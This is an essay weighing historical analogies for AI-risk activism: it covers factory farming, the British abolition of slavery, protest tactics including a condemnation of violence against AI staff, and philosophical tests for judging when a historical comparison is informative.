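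The comparison with factory farming is much less helpful on whether AI systems can suffer at all. Chickens have nerves and brains that evolved from the same origins as ours, and in one experiment lame chickens ate more of a feed that contained a painkiller than healthy ones did. A language model trained on human writing can produce sentences about pain whether or not it feels any, so its words are poor evidence. People might cause suffering on a huge scale without noticing, or, to protect something that feels nothing, they might give up useful work and hesitate to shut down a dangerous system. The question of AI suffering falls outside AI risk in the strict sense, since the possible victims are the machines.

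### Whether animals should come first

The remaining argument is that people who want to prevent suffering should deal with factory farming before AI, because the suffering on farms is certain. This is an argument against urgent action on AI, and it goes further than Gainsburg did.

Animal advocates can point to progress, which matters because a campaign may fail even when the harm it opposes is certain. More than 90% of American laying hens lived in cages in 2010, and by 2025, according to Faunalytics, about 60% did. Much of the change followed pressure on food companies and laws in a few states. Campaigners for an AI pause can't point to a comparable result, so a donor who wants evidence of success has a good reason to prefer campaigns for hens, though one who goes by expected lives saved might still choose AI.

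Some animal advocates reply that AI will determine what happens to farming anyway. They think that either AI progress will slow down, because of technical limits or a deliberate choice, or superintelligence will transform the world so thoroughly that today's plans for animals become irrelevant. They don't find it plausible that AI could do everything people can do while factory farms carry on as before.

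To illustrate the speed of such a change, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines someone living in England from 1520 to 2020 who experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so the five centuries feel like five years. The first year brings religious upheaval but hardly alters daily life. In the fourth year, railways, the telegraph, electric light and aeroplanes all arrive within months of each other. People living alongside AIs that think 100 times faster than they do might have a similar experience.

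The advocates who make this argument criticise colleagues who expect AI to change only one thing at a time. For example, a common prediction is that AI will solve the technical problems of growing meat from cells but farm lobbies will keep it illegal. That assumes today's politics will survive machines that lobby and legislate better than any human. An uncontrolled superintelligence that destroyed all life would also kill the animals. These advocates would therefore rather campaign for a pause, or try to influence how much AI systems care about animals. Even if there were already a 90% chance that a well-controlled superintelligence would treat animals well, they think it could be worth working to raise that chance to 91%.

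This reasoning depends on superintelligence arriving fairly soon. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread over decades, ordinary reforms will have plenty of time to do good. Short timelines would reduce the value of those reforms without eliminating it. If advanced AI ended factory farming in ten years, a campaign that got hens out of cages in three would still prevent seven years of confinement. Also, the stranger and less predictable the world after superintelligence, the harder it is to know which actions today would help animals in it.

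The claim that there is "no middle ground" is also too strong. A superintelligence that served people who like meat from real animals might supply it more efficiently than any farm does now. That would be a form of lock-in, of present tastes rather than the Spanish Crown's religion. Cheap cultivated meat might remove most of the demand, but some people would still prefer meat from animals, and an obedient superintelligence would have no reason to overrule them.

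Whether animal advocates should want a pause in AI development depends on what they expect AI to do. If a well-controlled AI would soon abolish factory farms, a pause would prolong factory farming. If it would make factory farms permanent, a pause would give advocates time to change people's minds first. Advocates who mainly fear an uncontrolled AI have the same reason as everyone else to slow down.

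Few EAs treat the choice between causes as all or nothing. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Rethink Priorities' report on the movement's 2024 survey, found that at least half of respondents thought each cause should receive significant resources. A donor can still give each pound to only one cause, but people can take their skills from one cause to the other. Elmore, for example, worked on animal welfare before she began campaigning against the AI companies.

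## Whether abolition was inevitable, and what follows for acting early

Campaigning against factory farms or AI companies makes sense only if campaigns can change what happens. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, uses the abolition of slavery to argue that they can. The book defends *longtermism*, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. Its longest historical example, the British anti-slavery movement, only weakly supports his view if slavery would have ended at about the same time anyway.

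### Electricity and neckties

MacAskill asks whether abolition was more like electricity, which was more or less bound to spread once people had the idea, or more like the necktie, which men adopted almost everywhere but easily might not have. He thinks slavery could have lasted to the present day if there had been no determined abolitionist movement.

MacAskill thinks a society's values are easy to shape at some times and hard to change at others. Prospect reports that he compares them to glass being blown, which is still molten today but may soon harden. The hardening represents lock-in, which is also the danger in the story of Columbus and the Spanish Crown. He thinks advanced AI could cause lock-in.

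To judge how much an action matters in the long run, he multiplies three quantities, which Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, explains in a critical review:

- *Significance* is how good or bad the result is, on average, while it lasts.
- *Persistence* is how long it lasts.
- *Contingency* is whether the result would have come about anyway, and if so how much later.

France's first abolition of slavery was highly significant but did not last. The revolutionary government freed the slaves in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, and France did not end it for good until 1848.

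Low contingency can reduce the credit people deserve for even a permanent achievement. Suppose slavery stays abolished for a million years, but would have ended 300 years later without the campaigners. The campaigners then deserve credit for 300 of those million years of freedom, so the contingency is 0.03%.

### Whether slavery was already in decline

The best-known argument that slavery was ending anyway comes from the historian Eric Williams. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution, but that by the early nineteenth century the West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and British business increasingly favoured free trade. He thought this gave the new industrialists good reason to get rid of slavery.

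He was attacking a flattering national story, one the Victorian historian W. H. Lecky told when he placed England's crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations (quoted in Wyman-McCarthy, 2023, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*).

Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977), a reply to Eric Williams, uses trade figures to argue that Britain's slave system was still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis 2017) quotes Drescher's conclusion that slavery was more important to the British economy around 1800 "than ever before or after".

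West Indian planters were in financial trouble in 1807. They had borrowed to grow more sugar after the revolt in Saint-Domingue ruined their largest competitor, and then Napoleon tried to shut British goods out of Europe. One member of Parliament estimated that the net income of the West Indian colonies had fallen by at least half between 1796 and 1805. But a slump doesn't show that an industry is in long-term decline, and the planters asked for subsidies and tax breaks so that they could carry on.

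According to Wyman-McCarthy, research in the 1970s disproved the claim about falling profits, while the claim about free-trade ideas lasted longer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown said he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

Logos' *What We Owe the Past*, a hostile essay on MacAskill's book, complains that MacAskill dismisses Eric Williams out of hand and cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn as an ally, although Blackburn thinks his own findings fit a strong version of Williams's thesis. But Blackburn's book ends in 1800 and is mostly about how slavery grew and what it contributed to British industry. It can support Williams on the sources of industrial wealth without supporting him on why slavery ended, which is the question that matters here.

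Others argue that modern economies would have had no use for slaves. Brown answers that slaves have often done skilled work, including many administrative jobs in the Roman Empire, and that people have also kept them for sex, for status and as soldiers. Nazi Germany, an advanced industrial country, forced millions of foreigners to work in its factories and on its farms.

### Why the movement began when it did

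Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth. He finds it hardest to explain why anyone started a movement at all. Late Roman thinkers already held that slavery was contrary to nature. Europeans had talked about natural rights for centuries without applying them to enslaved Africans, and Christian theologians had defended slavery for even longer. Brown concludes that ideals were not enough and that ending slavery also had to seem useful to important people.

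The Quakers were the first community to reject slaveholding consistently. In Pennsylvania and the other northern colonies, slaves made up at most a fifth of the population, so Quakers could condemn slavery without threatening their whole economy. Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but its economy depended on sugar that slaves grew, and its Quakers produced no important abolitionists. This comparison is unusually informative because the religion was the same in both places. It also supports the complaint in Logos that MacAskill separates moral change from economic interest, since the argument against slavery spread among Quakers only where accepting it did not threaten the whole economy.

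During the American Revolution, the two sides then began using slavery to discredit each other. British writers mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists blamed the British merchants who had shipped the slaves to them. Neither side was proposing to free anyone. But by blaming each other they treated slavery as something people had chosen, and opposing it became a way to show virtue. In 1787 Thomas Clarkson and a small, mostly Quaker group set up a committee in London to end the slave trade.

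Brown thinks the campaign's success became far more likely once it was permanent, though the date still depended heavily on luck. The House of Commons rejected abolition by 87 votes to 83 in 1798 and passed it by 124 to 49 in 1804, but the Lords postponed it. In 1806 a government friendly to abolition came to power for unrelated reasons. It lasted about a year and passed the ban in that time.

Brown has not always put his conclusion so strongly. He told Asterisk he was not saying that abolition was "unlikely or highly contingent", only that it did not follow naturally from modernisation. In both interviews he said that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Other countries provide little independent evidence, because most abolished slavery after Britain had set an example or pressured them. The northern American states had all passed emancipation laws by 1804, before Britain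 banned even the slave trade, but slavery was much less important to them than to the sugar islands.

### What enslaved people did

In 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the most productive sugar colony in the world, rose against their owners. Over the next thirteen years they defeated the planters, a British invasion and an army sent by Napoleon. They declared independence as Haiti in 1804, having won their freedom by revolt rather than through the work of campaigners in London.

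The revolt at first frightened many British politicians away from reform. Later it weakened one of the main arguments for the slave trade, because France could no longer dominate the sugar market if Britain gave up the trade. Some British soldiers who had served in the Caribbean wars entered Parliament and described slavery to their colleagues.

In 1823, colonists in Demerara, now part of Guyana, suppressed a revolt and killed about 250 enslaved people. The British public was more outraged that a white missionary, whom the colonists had blamed for the revolt, died in prison. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of people rebelled in Jamaica. Anthis and Anthis report that in the year before emancipation, a planter, a vice-admiral and two members of the government warned that Britain might lose its colonies if it didn't free the slaves soon.

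Animal Charity Evaluators notes that only a few former slaves, such as the writers Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, had a chance to influence opinion in the British campaign before 1807. Logos criticises MacAskill for mentioning the resistance of the enslaved only in passing. MacAskill does list "formerly enslaved activists, and enslaved rebels" among those who ended slavery, but he gives much more space to one Quaker.

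The revolts make it less plausible that abolition depended on a few people such as Clarkson, since slaves resisted wherever there was slavery. But they had resisted for thousands of years, and no revolt before Haiti's had permanently overthrown a slave colony. Brown thinks the success in Haiti owed much to the unusual circumstances of the French Revolution. So the revolts are evidence that slavery could have ended another way, but not that it would have ended by any particular date.

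### Whether a few decades are enough

Plant finds it hard to believe that slavery would never have ended. He points out that many people had similar ideas about the rights of women, gay people and animals at around the same time, and guesses that such changes would have come within decades no matter who started them. He considers 300 years a generous estimate, but even that is very short for a book subtitled *A Million-Year View*.

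Plant's comparison with other movements is weaker than it looks, because Brown says the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the one against slavery, so the two are not independent examples. But Plant doesn't need a precise date for abolition, since MacAskill has to show that the early abolitionists changed the very distant future, and nobody has evidence for that.

Piper, reviewing *What We Owe The Future*, thinks the example shows something more ordinary, that slavery was worth abolishing mainly for the sake of enslaved people already alive and their children and grandchildren. By that standard, abolition even a few years earlier was worth a great deal. British ships carried more than 300,000 people into slavery between the narrow vote of 1798 and the ban in 1807.

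Piper also asks what share of the people who tried to shape the distant future succeeded. The founders of the United States largely created the kind of country they wanted, but others at the time founded governments that soon collapsed, several of them in France. MacAskill shows that lasting change is possible but says much less about how likely such attempts are to succeed, so his argument has the same selection problem as lists of correct warnings.

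Piper's point about abolition makes the case for acting on AI simpler. An AI catastrophe would harm people who are alive now, so even someone who doesn't care about the distant future has a reason to prevent it. Longtermism matters more to the choice of what to work on. MacAskill put the chance of losing control to AI this century at about 3%, and worried more that people would succeed in giving AI the narrow values of their own time. In that case, improving those values first is important. If Piper is right that we are more likely to fail to control an AI's goals, better human values won't help, because the AI won't follow them.

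### From the slave trade to the AI race

The contingency of abolition supports one of the five claims of urgency, "preventable by acting now". The slave trade was profitable, international and protected by a strong lobby. Its defenders said that foreigners would continue it if Britain stopped, but Britain stopped anyway. This counts against the view that no government could ever restrain an industry like AI.

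Even if abolition was not inevitable, that is not evidence that AI is dangerous. A campaign against a harmless technology could also succeed through skill and luck, as some scares about ordinary inventions did. It also doesn't show that any particular campaign will work. If abolition required a war in America, a man as persistent as Clarkson and a friendly government that lasted a year, people with equally good arguments could have failed.

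Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the importance of the historical moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to campaign now, because if the moment was decisive, Clarkson might have achieved almost nothing had he been born forty years earlier.

Some signs suggest that the moment to act on AI has arrived. The heads of the largest companies now say that a slower pace is possible and desirable, which makes the race look like a choice, as slavery did after the quarrel between Britain and its colonies. But Brown notes that most people in Britain could oppose slavery without giving anything up. Someone in Nottingham could sign a petition against it and go on living as before. Many voters now use AI at work, and some hope it will cure them of a disease, so they would lose something under strict limits.

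The biggest problem with the comparison is that abolition was slow. Four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery in 1688, and Britain passed a law to end slavery 145 years later. Even the organised campaign took 20 years to stop the trade and about 50 to free the slaves. At that pace, a movement that began in 2026 would win its first major law in 2046. But Amodei fears a serious AI disaster within months, and even the slower development of superintelligence that Kokotajlo hopes for would take a decade.

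Parts of the campaign moved much faster. In 1814 a peace treaty allowed France to resume its slave trade for five years. British abolitionists collected more than 750,000 signatures against this in just over a month, from a population of around 12 million. The French king agreed to a ban, though his government didn't enforce it. Electoral reform brought in a more sympathetic Parliament in 1832, and emancipation followed within a year. In each case campaigners already had their supporters and arguments in place. People who expect advanced AI soon have a similar reason to draft laws and test ways of verifying compliance before politicians ask, since a political opening may be brief. The treaty to protect the ozone layer is a more encouraging precedent than abolition, because governments signed it only thirteen years after the first warning.

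### Lessons for campaigners

MacAskill draws one practical lesson from the movement, that reformers must be willing to endure ridicule. Wyman-McCarthy wonders whether he would have found more useful lessons in recent research on how varied the anti-slavery coalition was.

Anthis and Anthis looked for such lessons on behalf of the Sentience Institute, which wanted to help campaigns against animal farming. Their main recommendations include these:

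- Campaign for new laws more than for changes in what people buy. At its peak the boycott of West Indian sugar may have cut sales by a third to a half, but only 4–6% of the population took part and the damage didn't last.
- Start with a reform that most people can accept but that would seriously weaken the industry, as the ban on the slave trade did.
- Launch petitions, books and memorable images at the same time.
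- Blame society as a whole, and treat people in the industry as having made a bad investment. The abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton told Parliament in 1823 that he thought slaveholders more "unfortunate than culpable".
- If moral arguments are not enough, look for indirect ways to shrink the industry.

The second of these suits AI quite well, because governments can limit the most powerful new systems without most people having to give up their chatbots. Buxton's approach is the opposite of the campaign to shame AI company staff as evil.

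In 1806, abolitionists backed a law to stop British traders from supplying slaves to France and its allies. They presented it as a wartime measure and said little about slavery. Historians' estimates of how much of the British trade it cut off range from a quarter to three-quarters. AI campaigners could likewise support rules on computer security or energy that also slow the AI race. Hiding their purpose would be riskier for them than it was for the abolitionists, because much of their influence depends on being trusted about technical facts.

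The study can't show which of these tactics worked. Anthis and Anthis acknowledge that the historical record is incomplete, that historians disagree about it, and that lessons transfer less well the more two movements differ. They relied heavily on one popular history, Adam Hochschild's *Bury the Chains*. Faunalytics' *What Can British Anti-Slavery Teach Us About Animal Advocacy?* adds that the study mostly notes a correlation between certain tactics and the end of slavery. The abolitionists won after using all these tactics, and might have won sooner without some. A better test would include movements that used similar tactics and failed.

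Which past movement to copy is also open to dispute. An article from The Open University calls the British antislavery campaign "abolitionism from above" and advises people who want to abolish prisons not to copy it. Sentience Institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, which draws on five case studies, advises new movements for future beings, such as AI systems that might be able to feel, to become credible and professional before trying a wider range of tactics. The AI safety movement spent years doing something similar, through research and quiet lobbying. Whether it should now broaden its tactics depends partly on how much time is left.

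### Gradual and immediate demands

British campaigners asked for different things at different times.

| Period | Main demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1787–1807 | End the slave trade | Parliament banned the trade, but slavery did not wither away as many had expected |
| 1823–1830 | Improve conditions and end slavery by steps | Colonial governments and planters evaded most of the reforms |
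| 1830–1833 | Free the slaves at once | Parliament ended slavery but allowed forced labour until 1838 |

The reforms of the 1820s show how an industry can comply on paper. Slaves in Trinidad gained the right to buy their freedom at an appraised price, but in 1826 officials valued one woman at three times what her owner had paid. On Mauritius, slaves could complain of cruelty in court, but the authorities punished complainants more often than owners.

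Elizabeth Heyrick, a former schoolteacher, had attacked this approach in her 1824 pamphlet *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition*. In 1826 the women's anti-slavery society in Sheffield became the first to demand immediate emancipation. Four years later the Birmingham women decided to withhold their yearly donation from the national society until it gave up gradualism.

Anthis and Anthis think the failed reforms helped, because they convinced moderate politicians that planters would never improve slavery voluntarily. They infer from this that small reforms usually build momentum if campaigners call them steps towards a larger goal and don't exaggerate their benefits, and if the industry fails to carry them out fully.

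The voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 could have the same effect if they broke it openly. But waiting for a reform to fail is safe only if people can see the failure and survive it. Planters who ignored the rules on whipping continued a known cruelty, whereas a company that ignored the rules on a dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed. That is a good reason to make even the first step enforceable. Britain learned that its ban on the slave trade needed stronger enforcement. The fines in the 1807 Act were too small to stop traders, so Parliament made slave trading a serious crime in 1811, and naval patrols later cut the trade from the areas they covered by about three-quarters.

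Heyrick's argument for immediacy applies only partly to AI. Every year of gradual emancipation left people in slavery, whatever happened later. Gradual limits on AI need not make anyone less safe, provided they are strict enough by the time dangerous systems arrive. The choice between an immediate pause and gradually tightening limits therefore depends mostly on how soon those systems will arrive, which we can't learn from the history of slavery.

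### Mass protest

MacAskill gives a lot of space to the Quaker Benjamin Lay, whose picture he keeps on his desk. In 1738 Lay stood up at a Quaker meeting and ran a sword through a hollow book in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice. The juice spattered the people around him like blood. Other Quakers disowned him. Logos points out that Lay also rejected the values of the marketplace, a fact MacAskill leaves out.

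Anthis and Anthis count Lay's protests as failures, and advise against dramatic demonstrations at least until the public broadly supports the specific goal. But Lay lived to hear, in 1758, that Philadelphia's Quakers had begun to discipline members who traded in slaves. Even if he deserves some of the credit, the change took twenty years, and people who expect superintelligence soon may not think they have that long.

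AI has already led to several kinds of protest. PauseAI holds lawful demonstrations, while a smaller group, Stop AI, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. One of the hunger strikers asked DeepMind to promise to stop releasing more powerful models if its rivals did the same.

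Supporters of mass protest argue that companies can always outspend campaigners on lobbying, so politicians will act only if many voters care. They can point to the petitions against the slave trade. They also have an advantage that campaigners against slavery and factory farming lacked, because nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would harm can protest, and many can vote. Opponents worry that protests will turn AI into a party-political issue, make experts lose their access to officials, and draw attention to the protesters' behaviour.

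Experiments provide some evidence on both sides. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that reading about extreme tactics, such as blocking a road, made people less supportive of a movement. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that one group's radical tactics increased support for a moderate group in the same cause. So Stop AI may damage its own reputation and still help PauseAI. But these studies measured opinions shortly after people read a description, and whether a law passes depends on much more than that.

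Polls suggest that the public is worried about AI, but worry doesn't meet the test that Anthis and Anthis propose, which is support for a specific goal. While that support is uncertain, ordinary marches and petitions are less risky than blockades, and they can help build it.

### Threats and violence

The comparison with slavery can be dangerous, because many people now think violence against slaveholders was justified. Heyrick defended slave revolts as self-defence. In 1859 John Brown, a white abolitionist, seized a federal armoury at Harpers Ferry in Virginia, hoping to start a slave revolt, and he still has many admirers. Someone who believes that AI companies may kill everyone could decide that attacking their staff is also self-defence.

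In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a possible threat. Stop AI said that one of its members had assaulted another who refused him access to the group's money, and had made statements renouncing non-violence. The group said it had expelled him, told the police and warned the security staff of the leading AI companies.

Stop AI was right to treat this as an emergency, and not only because of the harm to the victims. Enslaved rebels were fighting people who held them captive, and they had no vote and little protection from the courts, whereas opponents of AI can vote, sue, publish and march. Killing or frightening an engineer would free nobody, and other people at that company or its rivals would continue the work. Such attacks would also make governments less willing to listen to the people asking for a treaty.

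Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME said that countries should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre to enforce an international agreement. The essay is sometimes read as a call for violence, but he has rejected attacks by individuals. Any law against building superintelligence would need some means of enforcement, as the ban on the slave trade needed the navy. That is very different from a person acting on a private forecast, because the state would be enforcing a public rule.

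Campaigners who believe that AI may kill us all shouldn't have to hide that belief, even though they can't control everyone who hears it. But they can choose how they describe the people who build AI. Buxton thought slavery was a terrible crime, yet still spoke of slaveholders as people he hoped to win over.

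## How to tell when a historical comparison is informative

People have used the history of abolition to argue for gradual laws, immediate bans, patient persuasion and even violence. A case that seems to support so many conclusions is a poor guide unless we can tell which of them it does support. Philosophers, historians and political scientists have proposed several tests for this, mostly without AI in mind.

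### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for sorting the features of two cases, and Mary Hesse later built on them. The *positive analogy* is the set of known similarities between the cases, and the *negative analogy* is the set of known differences. The *neutral analogy* is the set of features of the source case that may or may not have a counterpart in the target case.

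One similarity between AI and the atomic bomb, part of the positive analogy, is that scientists warned about both in advance. One difference, part of the negative analogy, is that governments built the bomb in secret during a war, whereas companies build AI and sell it to the public. The neutral analogy consists of features that the two may or may not share. For example, Hiroshima left governments in little doubt about what the bomb could do, but nobody knows whether AI will provide an equally clear demonstration before an irreversible catastrophe.

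Only the neutral analogy can teach anyone something new about AI, since people already know the rest of the comparison. It is also where speakers most easily make mistakes. For example, someone who assumes that a first AI disaster will unite governments as Hiroshima did is treating an unknown as if it were a known similarity.

Hesse also thought that the shared features must be causally connected to the predicted feature, and that the cases must not differ in any essential way. Physicists once learned a great deal about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, but they later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Hesse thought this made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

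These conditions can exclude good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, only a strong correlation. Guessing was reasonable because he could test the guess, and he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction that way, so comparisons that support such a prediction should meet a higher standard than Franklin's.

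### Connecting the likeness to the outcome

According to the philosopher Paul Bartha, a good analogy requires a clear connection, in the source case, between the shared features and the outcome. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no known difference that would break it.

Bartha gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but most of the differences don't matter. To assess the analogy, Bartha would check whether any fact used in the proof for rectangles fails for boxes.

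One way to test a historical comparison is to identify what the explanation of the past case depended on and look for a counterpart to each factor in the present one. The case for acting early on Covid depended on rapid doubling, a delay of a week or more between infection and serious illness, and a limited number of hospital beds. Applying it to AI requires a counterpart for each. AI is increasingly used to build the next generation of AI, which is some evidence that progress compounds as infections did. Running out of hospital beds might correspond to losing control of an AI system, but nobody knows at what point that would happen.

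Counting likenesses is an unreliable way to defend a comparison, because an added likeness can weaken the argument. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold makes life harder, so the Antarctic microbes are a better reason to expect life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

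### Lists for people who have to decide quickly

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a Harvard course on the uses of history to mid-career officials. According to The New York Review of Books, they found that their students knew surprisingly little history but constantly cited it to support decisions they already believed were right. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and May recommend that officials first list what they know about the present problem, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. Officials should then list the similarities and differences between the present and any past case that comes to mind.

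Neustadt and May's main example is President Truman's response to North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Truman believed that communism was acting just as Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese had acted in the 1930s, and none of his advisers questioned the comparison. Neustadt and May think he was right to defend South Korea. But the League of Nations' failure in the 1930s was that it did not repel invaders and restore borders. Truman went further and invaded the North, and China entered the war. A written list might have shown him that the comparison with the 1930s did not support invading the North.

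*ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015) quotes a passage in which Neustadt and May also grade analogies by their allure and call the comparison between Korea and the 1930s "irresistible". A list is most useful when an analogy is irresistible, because people then feel no need to check it.

A list of likenesses and differences can also serve as propaganda. In 1965 President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a useful guide to America's prospects there. He found almost no likenesses and many differences. France had fought for a colony, for example, with half a million troops and an unstable government at home, whereas America was helping an independent country and had made only a small commitment. Bundy wanted to justify a larger war, and he compared the end of France's war with the beginning of America's. A comparison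 with France in 1950 would have been fairer. By 1968 America also had half a million troops in Vietnam, and the war was unpopular at home.

The result of a historical comparison with AI can depend on the date chosen. Comparing the AI systems of 2026 with the atomic bomb of 1945 mostly reveals differences in destructive power, while comparing them with nuclear physics in 1939 reveals fewer differences. Writers therefore need to justify the date as much as the episode.

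Neustadt and May found another useful question in the swine flu scare of 1976. At a meeting of the government's advisers, a public health expert named Alexander asked what information, such as the timing or location of new outbreaks, would change the group's mind about vaccinating the whole country. He never got an answer. Neustadt and May think that pursuing the question would have shown how little scientific data the advisers had and how heavily they relied on the memory of the 1918 flu pandemic.

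Neustadt and May offer the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that careful use of history works. Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, recounts that Kennedy's advisers used analogies sparingly and examined those they used, including Suez and Pearl Harbor. He also cites the political scientist Margaret Wyszomirski, who complained that Neustadt and May never compare their cases systematically. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether careful reasoning about history led to better decisions or whether Kennedy was also lucky. Still, making the lists takes about an hour, which is little time to spend before a war or an international treaty.

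### How leaders misused history over Vietnam

Leaders' bad analogies matter more if they shape decisions than if they only help sell decisions made for other reasons. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong drew on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that analogies did shape decisions, by helping leaders judge what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake, whether acting was right and whether it would succeed.

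Khong examined three analogies that influenced the decisions of 1965. The Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, suggested that giving way would lead to a larger war. The Korean War suggested that America could save South Vietnam, but also that too strong an attack on North Vietnam might bring in China. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 suggested that America might lose. Khong argues that together these analogies help explain why Johnson sent troops and bombed North Vietnam but increased the bombing only gradually.

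Part of Khong's explanation is that people tend to recall past cases that look like the present one on the surface, and keep believing in the comparison when evidence counts against it. The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a set of relations that holds in both cases, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A communist army crossing a border looked like Hitler's army crossing one, but this did not show that Vietnam's communists would go on to attack other countries if they won.

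Two people can learn opposite things from the same war. Lyndon Johnson concluded from Korea that America should be firm and not be afraid to use force, while George Ball, a senior State Department official, concluded that it should not fight another long, limited war.

*Beware of Munich* (Khong 2021) adds that the usual lesson of Munich depends on the untested assumption that Hitler would have backed down, or lost quickly, if Britain had stood firm in 1938. If such an assumption is false, the lesson is wrong even about the past case. Many lessons for AI depend on similar assumptions, for instance that slavery would have survived without Clarkson, or that Germany would have built a bomb if physicists had published their work on graphite.

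Khong writes that analogies have generally misled policymakers, and recommends reasoning from facts, principles and law. That may be too pessimistic, because the selection problem also affects research on analogies. Scholars have good reason to study disasters such as Vietnam, while a comparison that prevented a mistake would leave little for them to study.

### Whether a shared feature is evidence

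To support "likely enough", a comparison has to show that AI shares something with past warnings that proved right. Such a feature is evidence only if it is more common among true alarms than among false ones. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of true alarms with the feature ÷ share of false alarms with the feature

A person starts with the odds that a warning is true, before considering the feature, and multiplies them by the ratio:

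new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 serious warnings are true, so the starting probability, or *prior*, is 10%. If people at first dismissed 90% of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones, the ratio of these two rates is 1, and learning that people dismissed a warning doesn't change the probability that it is true. If 60% of true warnings have some other feature but only 20% of false ones do, the ratio is 3. Finding that feature in a warning raises the odds that it is true from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%.

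| Feature | True alarms with it (out of 100) | False alarms with it (out of 900) | Chance that such a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dismissed it at first | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| A feature three times as common among true alarms | 60 | 180 | 25% |

Dismissal might be evidence against a warning. Good evidence tends to persuade people, so they may dismiss a smaller share of true warnings than of false ones. If 10% of warnings were true, and people dismissed 60% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, a dismissed warning would have about a 7% chance of being true. So people who list true warnings that were dismissed also need to ask how many false ones were dismissed.

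Two features, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a probability of 10% to 50%, but only if they are independent. Expert warnings, for example, usually also describe a detailed mechanism, so counting both features fully would overstate the evidence.

Whether a warning gains support as people investigate it may be a better test than whether people dismissed it. The warning about the ozone layer gained support, while further calculation counted against Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the air. The record for AI is mixed. The break-ins of 2026 supported some of the warnings, but worried and sceptical forecasters still disagreed after studying the question together.

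All these percentages are guesses. Only four of Hansen and Tickner's 88 suspected false alarms met their definition, so reclassifying a single case would greatly change the share with any given feature. The test is still useful because it makes people look for false alarms that share the feature they emphasise.

The prior is an even bigger problem. Ben Garfinkel, who has written about how hard threats to human survival are to analyse, thinks it reasonable to start at around 10% on first hearing of some of them, then revise the figure as the risk becomes clearer. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) considered several groups of past or present cases that might supply a starting figure. One group was other possible causes of extinction, for which published estimates averaged about 0.0054%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that only to about 0.016%. Freitas-Groff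 considers this group a natural benchmark because the arguments about AI are also mostly intuitive, but notes that an AI that pursues goals may be more dangerous than an accident.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class, and that governments should not rely on estimates of its probability. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work. If they are right, the multiplication can show whether a comparison should raise our estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but not what that estimate should be.

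### The case against most AI analogies

Barnett, who thinks that societies usually overregulate new technology, is also sceptical of comparisons in general. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), he complains that analogies are "consistently mistaken for, and often deliberately intended as arguments". His examples include comparing AI to aliens, engineered viruses and nuclear weapons. He thinks such comparisons give listeners a detailed picture of how AI will behave, even though nobody has a credible model to support it.

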